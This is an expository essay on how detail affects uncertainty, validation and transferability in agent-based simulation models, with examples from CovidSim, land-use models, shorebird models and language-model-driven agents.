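The main objection to preferring a model with a narrow range of predictions is that its builder may have removed the uncertainty by assumption. As Elder and colleagues put it, "system uncertainties exist whether we model them or not". In the first example, fixing R at 1.5 gives a single prediction of 5,800 cases, but the true value of R is no better known than before.

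One case Puy's team studied is a good test of this objection. To estimate how much water farmers will take to irrigate a wheat crop, a modeller must calculate evapotranspiration, the water that evaporates from the soil and the plants. About 50 equations exist for the standard version of this quantity, and experts disagree about which is best. Two of the most popular can give results that differ by a factor of two or more.

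Puy and colleagues calculated irrigation needs with each of these two equations, then had the computer choose between them at random in each run. The random choice raised k_t from 5 to 6 and k_s from 2 to 3. This small increase in complexity came with a much wider range of results than either equation gave alone. The disagreement about the equations already existed, and the researchers conclude that choosing only one overlooks an important source of uncertainty. Their example therefore shows why modellers shouldn't choose the version with the narrowest range.

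Output spread is how much a model's results vary when its inputs vary, while predictive error is the distance between its prediction and what happens. Suppose one equation predicts a need for 400 to 500 units of water and the other predicts 800 to 1,000. If the true need is 850, a planner who uses only the first equation will get a narrow range but end up at least 350 units short.

The objection also applies to the team's advice on nuclear waste. They studied a model that follows radioactive material from a repository through a surrounding buffer and the rocks to the people who drink contaminated water. It has ten uncertain parameters. The number of influential parameters rises from one at the waste to two at the buffer, five in the rocks and six at the final stage. Uncertainty increases most between the buffer and the rocks, so the team recommends that regulators limit the radioactivity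 leaving the buffer instead of the dose people receive. Such a limit would be easier to defend scientifically, but to make it strict enough to protect people, regulators would still need some judgement about the dose a leak would cause.

A fair comparison includes the same uncertainty in the simple model as in the detailed one. If a modeller replaces the product of three factors with a single parameter, that parameter should have a relative spread of 0.54, because it stands for all three factors. A spread of 0.3 would make the simple model's predictions look more certain than they are. A narrower range is justified only if someone has measured the combined quantity directly. For example, the growth rate of an epidemic may be easier to measure than the number of contacts and the risk per contact. Calibrating the detailed model to the same growth rate would also narrow its range, by ruling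 out combinations of values that don't match.

Thorén and Gerlee (2024), in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, point out that a confidence interval depends on the choice of model. They call a model rigid if it can produce only a few kinds of result, such as an epidemic with a single peak. Rigid models tend to give narrower intervals because their few parameters are easier to pin down. But the interval from a single-peak model leaves out the possibility that the epidemic will have several peaks.

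Thorén and Gerlee are just as critical of a very detailed agent-based model of Sweden, which combined assumptions from eight fields, including demography, sociology and hospital logistics. It predicted 90,000 deaths by June 2020, but only about 6,000 people died. They blame the many poorly understood processes in the model. Those processes could explain a wide range of predictions, but a prediction 15 times the actual number also suggests that some assumptions were wrong in the same direction.

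Modellers can test how much their results depend on their modelling choices as well as on parameter values. Dumont, Alsaloum and colleagues (2025) did this in *Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations*, using a model that simulates the lives of Germany's population year by year and focusing on employment in 36 districts. They varied the statistical method, the number of variables used to predict who has a job, and whether to keep regional corrections in the projections. These choices affected the results more than uncertainty about the parameter values did. Adding variables such as education and the number of children gave the model more parameters and reduced predictive error for people whose data had not been used for fitting.

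### The uncertainty analysis of CovidSim

CovidSim is an agent-based model from Imperial College London that helped shape the British government's response to COVID-19 in March and April 2020. It places simulated people in households, schools, universities and workplaces, and has 940 input parameters. Computational scientists later examined how uncertainty in those inputs affected its predictions.

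The scientists could not vary all 940 of CovidSim's parameters, and many, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from CovidSim's developers, they selected 60 parameters for preliminary tests and found that 19 of these mattered enough to include in the final analysis. The finding that 19 of 940 parameters mattered most therefore depends partly on expert judgement about which ones to test.

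The scientists gave each of the 19 parameters a range based on data or expert opinion and treated all values within it as equally likely. They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In both, social distancing and the closure of schools and universities began when weekly intensive care cases rose above one threshold and stopped when they fell below another.

| | Stricter control | Looser control |
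|---|---|---|
| R0, the basic reproduction number | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that start / stop the measures | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Average relative spread of the inputs | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average relative spread of predicted deaths | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Output spread divided by input spread | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Variance due to parameters acting separately | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Variance due to the three most influential parameters | about 50% | about 67% |

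Imperial's original report had predicted 8,700 deaths over 800 days under stricter control. The new runs averaged nearly twice as many, and a few gave five or six times as many. Under looser control, a single run with the standard values reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible values reached that number in less than 200 days.

The three most influential parameters were how far social distancing reduced contacts, how long it took to start isolating patients, and the time between becoming infected and becoming infectious, which mattered mainly at the beginning. Parameters that describe the geography had comparatively little effect. Much of the spread in predictions therefore came from basic uncertainty about the disease and people's response to it, which a simpler model would share. Simple models can also amplify uncertainty. In the ten-generation example with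 one parameter, a small relative uncertainty in R becomes roughly ten times larger.

The analysis shows that CovidSim's predictions were highly uncertain, but it doesn't show that the model's detail caused the uncertainty. Testing that would require comparing CovidSim with a simpler version that had the same uncertainty about contacts, isolation and infectiousness. The scientists also varied the parameters independently, which may have produced combinations of values that don't occur in reality.

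Even this wide range did not include the number of deaths recorded in the UK. Both scenarios predicted too few, and the simulated epidemic started too slowly. The real epidemic had probably begun earlier than the model assumed, and varying the 19 parameters could not correct that. A wide range can still miss the true value because it covers only the uncertainties that someone has put into the analysis. Imperial's team had not claimed to forecast the exact number of deaths, and their main advice, to combine several measures, did not depend on it.

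### Interactions in other agent-based models

Interactions between parameters accounted for at most about a fifth of the variance in CovidSim, but they can matter much more in a far smaller model. *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (Saves, Mastio and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulation of foxes that hunt bandicoots, small marsupials that eat grass. The model has only 13 parameters, but interactions accounted for 69 percent of the variance in the chance that both species survive. The energy a bandicoot gains from eating explained 7.6 percent of the variance by itself and 46 percent with its interactions included. All 13 parameters had total effects above 5 percent, so k_t is 13.

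A modeller who tested the parameters one at a time could easily have dismissed most of them. However, the 69 percent figure doesn't describe the model under all conditions, because after a first round of runs the researchers narrowed three of the parameter ranges to exclude cases where extinction was almost certain. They also calculated the effects with a surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate the simulation, which correctly predicted the outcome of a run 80 percent of the time. Because of random chance, even a perfect predictor would have been right only about 90 percent of the time.

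Modellers use surrogates because sensitivity analysis takes so many runs. *DEpiABS* (2026) analyses an epidemic model using a common sampling method that requires 1,024 × (2d + 2) runs for d parameters. Ten parameters would require about 22,500 runs, and all 940 in CovidSim would require about 1.9 million. In the *DEpiABS* analysis, the probabilities of meeting and infecting other people had the largest effect on the number of infections. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) mentions a COVID-19 model with 14 parameters, where analysing only two to four of them took more than 10,000 runs. The review also warns that modellers who use one popular method can mistake random variation between runs for the effect of a parameter, and so might count too many parameters as influential.

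Some detailed models don't have a fixed list of inputs. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues, 2026) examines a farming simulation in which the dose of a third fertiliser treatment exists only if the farmer fertilises three times. Standard methods of sensitivity analysis assume that every parameter always has a value and varies independently. Filling in a default dose for farmers who never apply one can hide the influence of the earlier decision on how often to fertilise. The researchers developed a method that follows the sequence of decisions and adjusts for how often each parameter is used.

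Puy and colleagues acknowledge that a slow model with many uncertain inputs may be impossible to analyse properly. They suspect that detailed models keep their reputation partly because nobody can easily show how uncertain they are. In The Conversation, they argued that the burden of proof now lies with modellers who think that added detail makes estimates more accurate. That is reasonable when a modeller claims greater accuracy without validation data. But a modeller who leaves something out to narrow the range also has to show that the omission doesn't affect the answer.

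### Wide ranges and choices between policies

*Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* notes that adding factors to an agent-based model usually makes its results more uncertain. But if the predictions for two policies share errors, those errors can cancel when the policies are compared, so the comparison can be much more certain than either prediction.

Suppose that, without a policy, a disease will infect a million people and kill between 0.5 and 2 percent of them. The model predicts between 5,000 and 20,000 deaths without a policy, and between 3,500 and 14,000 with a measure that prevents 30 percent of infections. The death rate among infected people is the same in both cases, so the measure prevents 30 percent of deaths whatever that rate is. But the two ranges overlap, and an official who sees only the ranges might doubt that the measure works. Modellers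 can avoid this confusion by pairing the runs, as in the food industry model, and reporting the range of the difference.

The policy comparison remains uncertain if the parameter in doubt determines how well the policy works. If the measure might prevent anywhere from 0 to 60 percent of infections, pairing the runs can't remove that uncertainty. Uncertain inputs can also change which policy is best. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) reports an experiment with Sugarscape, a model whose agents gather and consume resources. The best combination of environmental policies depended on the pollution rate and on how much the agents needed to consume. For some objectives, it depended less on the minimum resources an agent could start with. A government in that position would gain more from measuring pollution and consumption than from estimating people's initial wealth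 precisely.

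## What detailed space and time add, and how they tie a model to one place

Suppose a health service is deciding whether a district of 1,000 people needs a second clinic. In the district, 900 people live in a town 2 km from the existing clinic, and 100 live in a village 40 km away. People will travel up to 10 km for care. The average distance to the clinic is 5.8 km, so in a model that uses only the average, everyone can already reach it and a second clinic gives no one new access to care. In a model with a map, a clinic in the village brings care to 100 people who had none. The average gives the wrong answer because the town is within the 10 km limit and the village is beyond it.

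Questions like this need real places in the model, and some other questions need real dates. But adding places and dates makes the results depend on choices about cell size and timing, and on the history of one place.

### Grids, networks and maps

An abstract grid like Schelling's is enough for a general question, such as whether mild preferences can separate two groups. A contact network records only who meets whom and leaves out geography. Modellers can use one to ask whether vaccinating the best-connected people first would slow an epidemic, but they need a map with distances and roads to work out where to put the vaccination centre.

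*A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) describes a model of this last kind. At each step, the program assigns each patient and caregiver a form of care based on the caregiver's capacity and how close they are to services. It also counts the hours of care that patients needed but didn't get. A planner could move a service on the map and see how that number changes.

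Modellers use both real and invented landscapes to study policy. Vedder, Rakowski and colleagues reviewed 50 models in *Building bridges between ecological and economic agent-based models of agriculture*. Of these, 37 assessed policies, including 22 that assessed policies governments had adopted or planned. Nine of the 50 used no empirical data. A model with an invented landscape may help explain how a subsidy changes farming, but a ministry can't use it to decide which valley to protect.

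### Cell size and starting layout

Many spatial models divide the land into cells, and the size of the cells can change the results. Suppose people are spread evenly, with 100 in each cell, and an infectious person has a 1 percent chance per day of infecting each other person in the same cell. That person infects about one other a day. If the modeller doubles the width of the cells, each one holds 400 people, and the same person infects about four a day. The disease is the same, so an infection probability fitted with one cell size is wrong for another. *Investigating the Influence of Spatial and Temporal Granularities on Agent-Based Modeling* reports that coarser space and coarser time both affected how the disease spread in a single epidemic model, including whether it burned out early.

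Smaller cells do not always improve a model. *Space Matters* (Raimbault, Cottineau and colleagues, 2019) cites a flood model whose predictions stopped improving once the cells were small enough. It also cites a version of Schelling's segregation model. At certain levels of tolerance, segregation appeared on an 8-by-8 board, but on a 100-by-100 board it appeared only with particular combinations of tolerance and empty space.

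In their own experiment, Raimbault's team tested whether where people live at the start of a run affects a model's results. Modellers often spread agents evenly over a grid, although real cities have dense centres and sparse edges. The team generated about 50 layouts, some with one centre and some with several, and used them to start Schelling's model and Sugarscape. The layout significantly affected the results of both. However, another team's Schelling model gave similar results whether the groups began mixed or fully separated. A modeller therefore has to test whether the layout matters before applying conclusions from an even grid to a city.

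### The length of a time step

A time step can be too long, just as a cell can be too large. Suppose each infected person infects 0.1 others a day and nobody recovers. With daily steps, the number of infected people grows by a factor of 1.1⁷ = 1.95 in a week. A modeller who switches to weekly steps and multiplies the rate by seven gets a factor of only 1.7, because people infected on Monday can't infect anyone until the following week. After ten weeks, the number of infected people has grown 790-fold in the daily version but only 202-fold in the weekly one. A weekly rate of 0.95 would remove the difference, but the modeller has to know to make that correction.

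To test some policies, a model must represent the time of day as well as the date. *Generating a Contact Matrix for Aged Care Settings in Australia* (2025) describes a simulation of contacts between staff and residents in a care home, where shifts start at 6:45, 14:30 and 22:25. A manager could use a model like this to test whether staggering the handovers would reduce contact between shifts. A model with one step per day could not be used for this because it would not separate the shifts.

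### Updating together or in turn

Modellers must also decide the order in which agents act within a step. In synchronous updating, all agents respond to the situation at the start of the step and change together. In asynchronous updating, they act one at a time, in a fixed or random order, and each responds to what earlier agents have just done.

In a small example, two farms, A and B, share a canal that can supply only one of them a day. Each waters its crops on either Monday or Tuesday, and a farmer whose day clashes with the neighbour's switches to the other day. Both start on Monday.

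| Step | Together | In turn, A first | In turn, B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A Monday, B Monday | A Monday, B Monday | A Monday, B Monday |
| 1 | A Tuesday, B Tuesday | A Tuesday, B Monday | A Monday, B Tuesday |
| 2 | A Monday, B Monday | A Tuesday, B Monday | A Monday, B Tuesday |
| 3 | A Tuesday, B Tuesday | A Tuesday, B Monday | A Monday, B Tuesday |

If the farmers act at the same time, they clash forever, and a water authority would conclude that it should impose a rota. But if they act in turn, the first to move solves the problem, and a rota adds nothing. The right version depends on whether real farmers can see their neighbour's decision before making their own.

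Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, found a similar reversal in a well-known simulation of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. The players occupy a grid of 99 by 99 cells, start with one defector among cooperators, and copy the most successful player nearby. When all the players updated together, cooperators and defectors were still forming elaborate patterns after 217 generations, but when they updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about 100. Huberman and Glance argue that most social systems have no common clock that makes everyone act at once. But they also found that more cooperation survived if players acted in turn on out-of-date scores, so the outcome depends on more than whether players update together or in turn.

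The order matters less in some models than in others. Radax and Rengs (2010), in *Timing matters*, compared a schedule in which every agent acts exactly once per step with one in which the computer draws agents at random, so some act twice and others not at all. Switching schedules hardly affected Schelling's model but had a much larger effect on a prisoner's dilemma in which agents also move, reproduce and die. Under one of the five settings they tried, the switch led to extinction in almost all runs. They suggest that order matters more when an agent's success depends on what another agent does, as it does for the two farmers.

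Radax and Rengs also describe Robert Axtell's model of how firms form, which closely matched data on the sizes and growth rates of US firms. The model randomly selected which agents acted. When Axtell instead made every agent act exactly once per step, the relationship between a firm's size and its growth rate reversed. A good match with data can therefore depend on the schedule for agents' actions as well as on their rules for behaviour.

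Modellers often don't explain their choice of schedule. In *Agent Scheduling in Opinion Dynamics*, Weimer, Miller and colleagues (2019) found little justification for the schedules used in models of how opinions spread, and showed that they could deliberately bias such a model by changing only the schedule. *VISA* (2026), a proposed standard for describing agent-based models, includes a table for the schedule because modellers still often fail to document it.

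Modellers may need to test the schedule and the cell size together. *Interaction between scale and scheduling choices in simulations of spatial agents* (Sengupta, Bonnell and Chapman, 2016) found that, in a model of foraging animals, the order in which the animals acted mattered more with some representations of the landscape than with others. The effect also depended on how unevenly the food was distributed.

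### When early chance events decide the outcome

In a path-dependent system, early events, including accidents, determine which of several outcomes follows. Suppose a suburb has two building sites, north and south, with one household on each. Every newcomer chooses a site with a probability equal to its share of the existing households. After many arrivals, the northern share is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100 percent. But once there are 100 households and 80 of them are in the north, the northern share will end up at about 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Even a correct model therefore can't usefully predict the long-run share at the start, though it can do so quite reliably once 100 households have settled.

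The effect of a policy also depends on when it begins, which a model without dates can't represent. If the council adds two households in the south at the start, the south's expected final share rises from 50 to 75 percent. If it waits until the split is 80 households to 20, the same two households raise the south's expected share from 20 to only 21.6 percent.

Path dependence makes validation difficult, as Brown, Page and colleagues showed in *Path dependence and the validation of agent-based spatial models of land use* (2005). They built an artificial landscape of 101 by 101 cells with attractive scenery in the northwest and southeast. New residents compare a sample of cells by scenery, distance from services and how built-up the surroundings are. New service centres open near recent arrivals, so the first settlers attract others.

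The researchers picked one run, in which the northwest filled up, and treated it as the true history. They then tried to reproduce it with 31 more runs of the same model, which was correct by definition because it had generated that history. They also tried a second model, in which residents also preferred the western edge, as if there were a lake there. This preference played no part in the true history.

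| | Correct model | Model with the false preference |
|---|---|---|
| Developed cells in the right place, on average | 35.1% | 64.1% |
| Standard deviation between runs (percentage points) | 33.6 | 6.1 |
| Cells developed in more than 90% of runs | 0 | 266 |

The false model scored much better because it nearly always sent people to the side that had happened to fill up, while the correct model sometimes filled the southeast instead. The correct model's average and standard deviation are close to what you would get if half its runs placed about 70 percent of the cells correctly and the other half almost none. In a separate experiment with stronger path dependence, a correct model averaged only 22.4 percent.

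Choosing the model with the higher score could lead to bad policy. If a council wanted to predict the effect of opening the first shops in the southeast, the false model would probably underestimate how many people would follow.

The correct model was still useful for some questions. Fewer than 10 percent of its runs showed development in 8,006 of the cells, and 98.8 percent of those cells were empty in the true history. It also reproduced general features such as the typical size of a built-up area. Brown and his colleagues therefore recommend separating the places where a model's runs agree from those where they don't. A planner could rely on such a model to identify land that will probably stay empty, but not to decide which of the two sides needs a new school.

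They also applied the model to Washtenaw County, Michigan, and compared its predictions with a 1995 land-use map. They invented two of the starting maps by shrinking the built-up areas of 1978 to represent earlier periods.

| Starting map | Years simulated | New development in the right place | Compared with random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, earliest | about 58 | 15.8% | 1.2 times as good |
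| Invented, later | about 52 | 18.6% | 1.6 times as good |
| 1978 | 17 | 13.7% | 3.4 times as good |
| 1990 | 5 | 3.5% | 2.3 times as good |

The shortest forecast has the lowest percentage because there was little new development to place and a lot of empty land. Compared with chance, the forecasts from 1978 and 1990 were better than the longer ones.

Path dependence doesn't account for all of these errors. In the areas where the runs disagreed, the model did worse than random placement from every starting map, and Brown and colleagues suspect that it left out something important, such as soil quality. They had also chosen its parameters partly by comparing about a dozen combinations with the same 1995 map, so even these scores may overstate the model's accuracy.

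### Land-use models against a forecast of no change

Most land stays the same from one decade to the next, so a forecast of no change can look very accurate. Suppose 5 cells out of 100 change, and a model predicts 5 changes but gets only 2 of them right. It misses 3 real changes and predicts 3 false ones, so it is right about 94 cells, while the forecast of no change is right about 95.

A better score for the model's skill is the figure of merit, which leaves out the land that everyone correctly expected to stay the same:

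figure of merit = hits / (hits + wrong hits + misses + false alarms).

Hits are cells where the model correctly predicted both a change and the new type of land. Wrong hits are cells where it correctly predicted a change but got the new type wrong. In the example, the figure of merit is 2 / (2 + 0 + 3 + 3) = 25 percent.

In 2008, a group led by Robert Gilmore Pontius compared 13 applications of nine land-change models from around the world (reviewed in Pontius, Castella and colleagues, 2018, *Lessons and challenges in land change modeling*). At the original resolution, the models were more accurate than a forecast of no change in only 7 of the 13 cases. In 12 cases, the error exceeded the correctly predicted change. The Santa Barbara application classified 97 percent of the map correctly, mainly because little had changed there.

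Even this record may overstate how well the models could predict the future. In seven cases, the modellers took the total amount of each land type from the final map, so the model predicted only where each type would be.

Only one of the nine models, applied to Cho Don in Vietnam, was agent-based, so the comparison can't show whether simulating individuals helps. It is more informative about spatial detail. In seven cases, most errors came from placing changes a fairly short distance from where they happened, and these errors shrank when the researchers compared the maps using much larger cells. The model of Worcester, Massachusetts, used cells 30 metres wide, although the researchers knew of no local user who needed such precision. At a scale of a few kilometres, it did better than the forecast of no change.

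Detailed maps also contain errors. According to Pontius and colleagues, map producers are often satisfied with 85 percent accuracy, but in many data sets less than 15 percent of the land changes. Some of the change a model learns to predict may therefore be mapping error. The researchers say it isn't clear whether more detail leads to better information or more error.

### Moving a fitted model to another place

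Building a map-based model in separate parts makes it easier to use elsewhere. In the Australian care-home model, the floor plan is a separate component, so a modeller can replace it without changing the rules for staff and residents. But another home may also have residents who need more help, or fewer staff, and a new floor plan wouldn't account for these differences.

A model's fitted behaviour can also reflect the history of the place it was fitted to. In Brown's false model, residents' preference for the west improved the fit only because the northwest had happened to develop first. In a county where the first settlers had gone east, the same preference would send new residents the wrong way. Refitting the model there would improve its score, but might only replace one historical accident with another. A modeller can reduce this risk by looking for independent evidence of a preference,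 such as a survey of people who have recently moved.

Using the same framework in several places doesn't test whether a fitted model transfers. Three models in the 2008 comparison had more than one application, including the Land Transformation Model, which covered both Detroit and the Twin Cities of Minnesota. But in all these applications, the modellers gave the model the final amount of each land type in the place they were predicting.

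To test directly whether a model transfers, a modeller could fit it in one region, then apply it to a second, keeping the behavioural parameters fixed and replacing only what can be measured there, such as roads and existing buildings. The modeller could then compare its predictions with those of a version refitted to the second region's earlier data, and with a forecast of no change. If the transferred model did nearly as well as the refitted one, its rules would probably describe something the two regions share. If it did worse than the forecast of no change, modellers would have little reason to use it in a third region without refitting.

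## How much detail to give the agents' decisions, including agents run by language models

A model that puts every household on the right street can still fail because its agents don't decide as people do. Suppose a government wants to slow the spread of flu by introducing sick pay. Workers earn 100 a day and currently lose all of it when they stay at home ill. To predict the effect, a modeller needs a rule for how each sick worker decides whether to go to work.

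### Five ways to represent a decision

| Type of rule | How a sick worker decides | What the modeller must measure or assume | Predicted effect of sick pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | stays at home with a 50 percent chance | how many stayed at home in the past, and that this will continue | none |
| Rule of thumb | stays at home if savings cover the lost pay | which rule people use, and how much they have saved | more workers can afford to stay at home |
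| Maximising utility | stays at home if working while ill is worse than losing the pay | what people value, how much, and what they know | depends on how bad it is to work while ill |
| Learning | repeats whatever has turned out better | what counts as better, and how fast people learn | grows with experience |
| Language model | a program describes the worker to a language model and carries out the reply | the language model, the description and the wording of the request | depends on the text the model produces |

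Fixed probabilities need the least data. Benenson's model of Yaffo, for example, gave households that had failed to find a home a fixed monthly chance of leaving the area. Agents that follow a rule of thumb can respond to a policy only if it changes something the rule takes into account. If simulated workers stay at home whenever they have a fever, sick pay has no effect on that decision.

Utility is a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that maximises utility compares all its options on this one scale, so the modeller has to know how people weigh money against health or time.

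A learning agent keeps an estimate of how each option turns out and revises it after each experience. A common formula is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate),

where α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. Suppose the government pays 60 a day to sick workers, so a day at home now costs them 40 instead of 100, but nobody tells them. With α = 0.1, a worker who has spent seven days at home still estimates the cost at about 69. At two sick days a year, that takes three and a half years, and a worker who never stays at home never finds out. The learning rate and the way news of the policy spreads therefore affect how soon the policy works.

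### The Lucas critique

A modeller who fits the fixed probability to records from before the reform will predict that sick pay changes nothing. The economist Robert Lucas made a general objection of this kind in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. *ADAGE* (2025), which describes a framework for learning agents, paraphrases it roughly like this: an economic model consists of people's best decision rules, and those rules change with people's circumstances, so a change in policy also changes the model.

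This is a strong reason to think that behavioural detail can make a model more general. Let c be the burden of working while ill, expressed in money, w the daily wage and s the sick pay. A worker stays at home if

c > w − s.

The modeller can use this rule for any level of sick pay, whereas the fixed probability holds only for the policy under which it was measured. But to use the rule, the modeller needs values for c, and records from before the reform may not supply them.

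| Burden of working while ill | Stay at home without sick pay | Stay at home with sick pay of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| evenly spread from 0 to 200 | 50% | 80% |
| evenly spread from 80 to 120 | 50% | 100% |

Both versions fit the past data perfectly, another example of the identifiability problem. A trial of sick pay in a few firms could show which is closer to the truth.

The critique also matters less for some policies than for others. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) explains that its importance depends on whether people see an intervention as ordinary variation or as a change that makes them alter their decision rules. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) draws on earlier work suggesting that people may take a long time to notice a modest change. Both papers are about models of whole economies, but the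 point applies to agents too. If a government raises sick pay from 60 to 62, the first version of the rule predicts that the share at home will rise from 80 to 81 percent, so a fixed probability of 80 percent would be nearly as good.

### Testing the argument on shorebirds

Ecologists, who call agent-based models individual-based models, have tested whether adaptive agents still work under new conditions. Stillman, Railsback and colleagues (2015) argue in *Making predictions in a changing world* that predictions should rest on the assumption that animals maximise their fitness, which is their success in surviving and reproducing. They consider this assumption more general and reliable than relationships observed in the past.

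In the shorebird models, each simulated bird needs a certain amount of energy each day. It chooses the feeding places and times that maximise its fitness, and competitors can slow its feeding. A bird that can't eat enough uses up its reserves and eventually starves. Deaths result from what happens to individual birds, so the modeller doesn't enter a death rate.

Stillman, Goss-Custard and colleagues (2000), in *Predicting mortality in novel environments*, calibrated a model of mussel-eating oystercatchers on the winters of 1976–80 and tested it on later winters, when there were more birds. Stillman, West and colleagues (2003), in *An individual behaviour-based model can predict shorebird mortality*, applied the approach to the Wash, a large bay in eastern England.

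The closest thing to a test of a policy prediction came from Cardiff Bay in Wales, where a barrage destroyed the mudflats that redshank fed on. In *Test of a behavior-based individual-based model*, Goss-Custard, Burton and colleagues (2006) adjusted one parameter so that the model matched the birds' mortality before the mudflats were lost, then predicted how much mortality would rise.

| Test | Predicted | Observed |
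|---|---|---|
| Oystercatchers, 1980–91 | mortality rises as the population grows | mortality rose as the population grew |
| Redshank, rise in winter mortality after habitat loss | 3.65% | 3.17% |
| Oystercatchers in the Wash, 1990–99 | told the years of low and high mortality apart | 1–2% in low years, 10–26% in high years |
| The Wash, simplified model | no deaths in any year | as above |

The redshank prediction was about 15 percent too high, a good result for conditions the model had not been fitted to. The predicted and observed mortality figures appear to be in percentage points. *Impacts of sudden winter habitat loss on the body condition and survival* reports a larger change, with the annual survival of adult redshank from the bay falling from 84.6 to 77.8 percent. The two studies measured mortality over different periods and perhaps in different groups of birds, so their figures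 needn't agree. Still, the test covers only one loss of habitat, and the prediction's apparent accuracy depends partly on which deaths are counted.

The redshank model also showed how to offset the loss of habitat, which a fitted death rate could not do. In the simulations, a new mudflat only a tenth the size of the lost area returned mortality to its original level. It lay high on the shore, so the birds could feed there when the tide covered the rest of the estuary.

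Some details mattered much more than others. The simplified model of the Wash left out competition between birds and differences in their ability to feed. Its birds therefore survived as long as there was enough food in total, whereas many real birds starved with food still available. A fishery manager who relied on it could have allowed too large a catch. But when Stillman and colleagues replaced the earlier model's detailed account of foraging with a simple curve linking food intake to the quantity of mussels, the model kept much of its predictive power. Its predictions were also more sensitive to the birds' energy needs than to their behaviour, so the decision rule doesn't fully explain the model's success.

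Brown and Stillman (2021), in *Evidence-based conservation in a changing world*, review 53 applications of these models to 28 species in nine countries. The early programs had to be rewritten for each new species or site. A more flexible framework called MORPH cut the time to build a model from years to months. The fitted models are still specific to their sites, and ecologists usually can't test them under the future conditions they are meant to predict. But by comparing sites, ecologists found that fisheries must generally leave more shellfish than the birds will eat, and this finding has influenced policy in the Wash and the Dutch Wadden Sea.

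Rules trained in one environment don't always work in another. Watkins and Rose (2013), in *Evaluating the performance of individual-based animal movement models in novel environments*, trained four movement rules for simulated fish in one set of conditions and tested them in three others. The rules generally did well, but two of them needed training conditions where habitat quality varied across space much as it did in the test conditions. A third moved the fish almost at random in most of the training environments and in all the new ones.

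People are harder to model than shorebirds. Brown and Stillman point out that waterbirds are easy to observe and their food hardly moves. Over one winter, a bird's main problem is getting enough to eat, and researchers can measure its energy needs. A sick worker may care about money, colleagues, a promotion and the risk of infecting others, and may misunderstand the sick-pay scheme. If a modeller assumes that workers maximise their income, the simulated workers will adapt to every policy, but they may not adapt as real workers would.

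### How a language-model agent takes a turn

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some modellers now use one to make their agents' decisions, so they don't have to write a rule for each situation. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists earlier uses, including simulations of a basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents and of measures against vaccine hesitancy.

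Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, describe the usual components: a persona, a memory, often a module for making plans, and a set of actions. In the sick-pay example, one turn might go as follows:

1. The program writes a prompt, the text given to the language model. It contains the persona (a warehouse worker of 45 with two children), relevant memories, today's situation (a fever, and sick pay of 60) and the permitted actions.
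2. The language model generates a reply, such as a decision to stay at home and a reason for it.
3. The program converts the reply into one of the permitted actions.
4. The program updates the simulated world. The worker loses 40 and can't infect anyone at the warehouse that day.
5. The program stores a note of what happened, which it may include in a later prompt.

The language model usually doesn't change during a simulation, so an agent "learns" only in the sense that its later prompts contain different memories. The same prompt can also produce different replies, which adds another source of randomness.

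Querying a language model for every decision is slow and expensive. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) groups similar agents into archetypes and uses one set of replies for each. This makes it feasible to simulate large populations, but agents of the same archetype share any errors in the replies.

### A comparison with 1,052 real people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can imitate particular people. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the measures, which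 showed how consistent their own answers were.

The researchers simulated every participant several times, giving the language model different information about the person each time. The main model in the current version of the study is Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers removed from its input the answers it was supposed to predict.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games (scale of 0 to 1) |
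|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or average choice, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details, such as age and gender | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Papers often cite an earlier version of the study, which found that simulated people predicted participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants' own repeated answers did. The current figure for the interview simulation is 87 percent. But predicting that everyone will give the most common answer scores 75 percent, so much of the score requires no knowledge of the individual.

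More detail about a person helped, though with diminishing returns. When the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. A conventional machine-learning method did about as well as the best of these simulations, at 72.6 percent, but it needed other participants' answers to the same question. The language model didn't need those answers, which is an advantage when a government wants to ask a new question.

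The games are more relevant to the Lucas critique because they involve incentives, but the additional information didn't help in them. None of the simulations was clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone, and the simulations tended to choose the option that earned the most money more often than people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. A simulation of sick pay or a carbon tax has to predict how people act in those situations.

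In the five experiments, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times too large with demographic details and 4.9 times too large with interviews and surveys. But the sizes of the simulated and real effects had a 0.92 correlation, so experiments with larger effects on people tended to have larger simulated effects too. A health agency might therefore be able to use such a simulation to pick the better of two campaigns while greatly overestimating that campaign's benefit, although five experiments are too few to rely on this.

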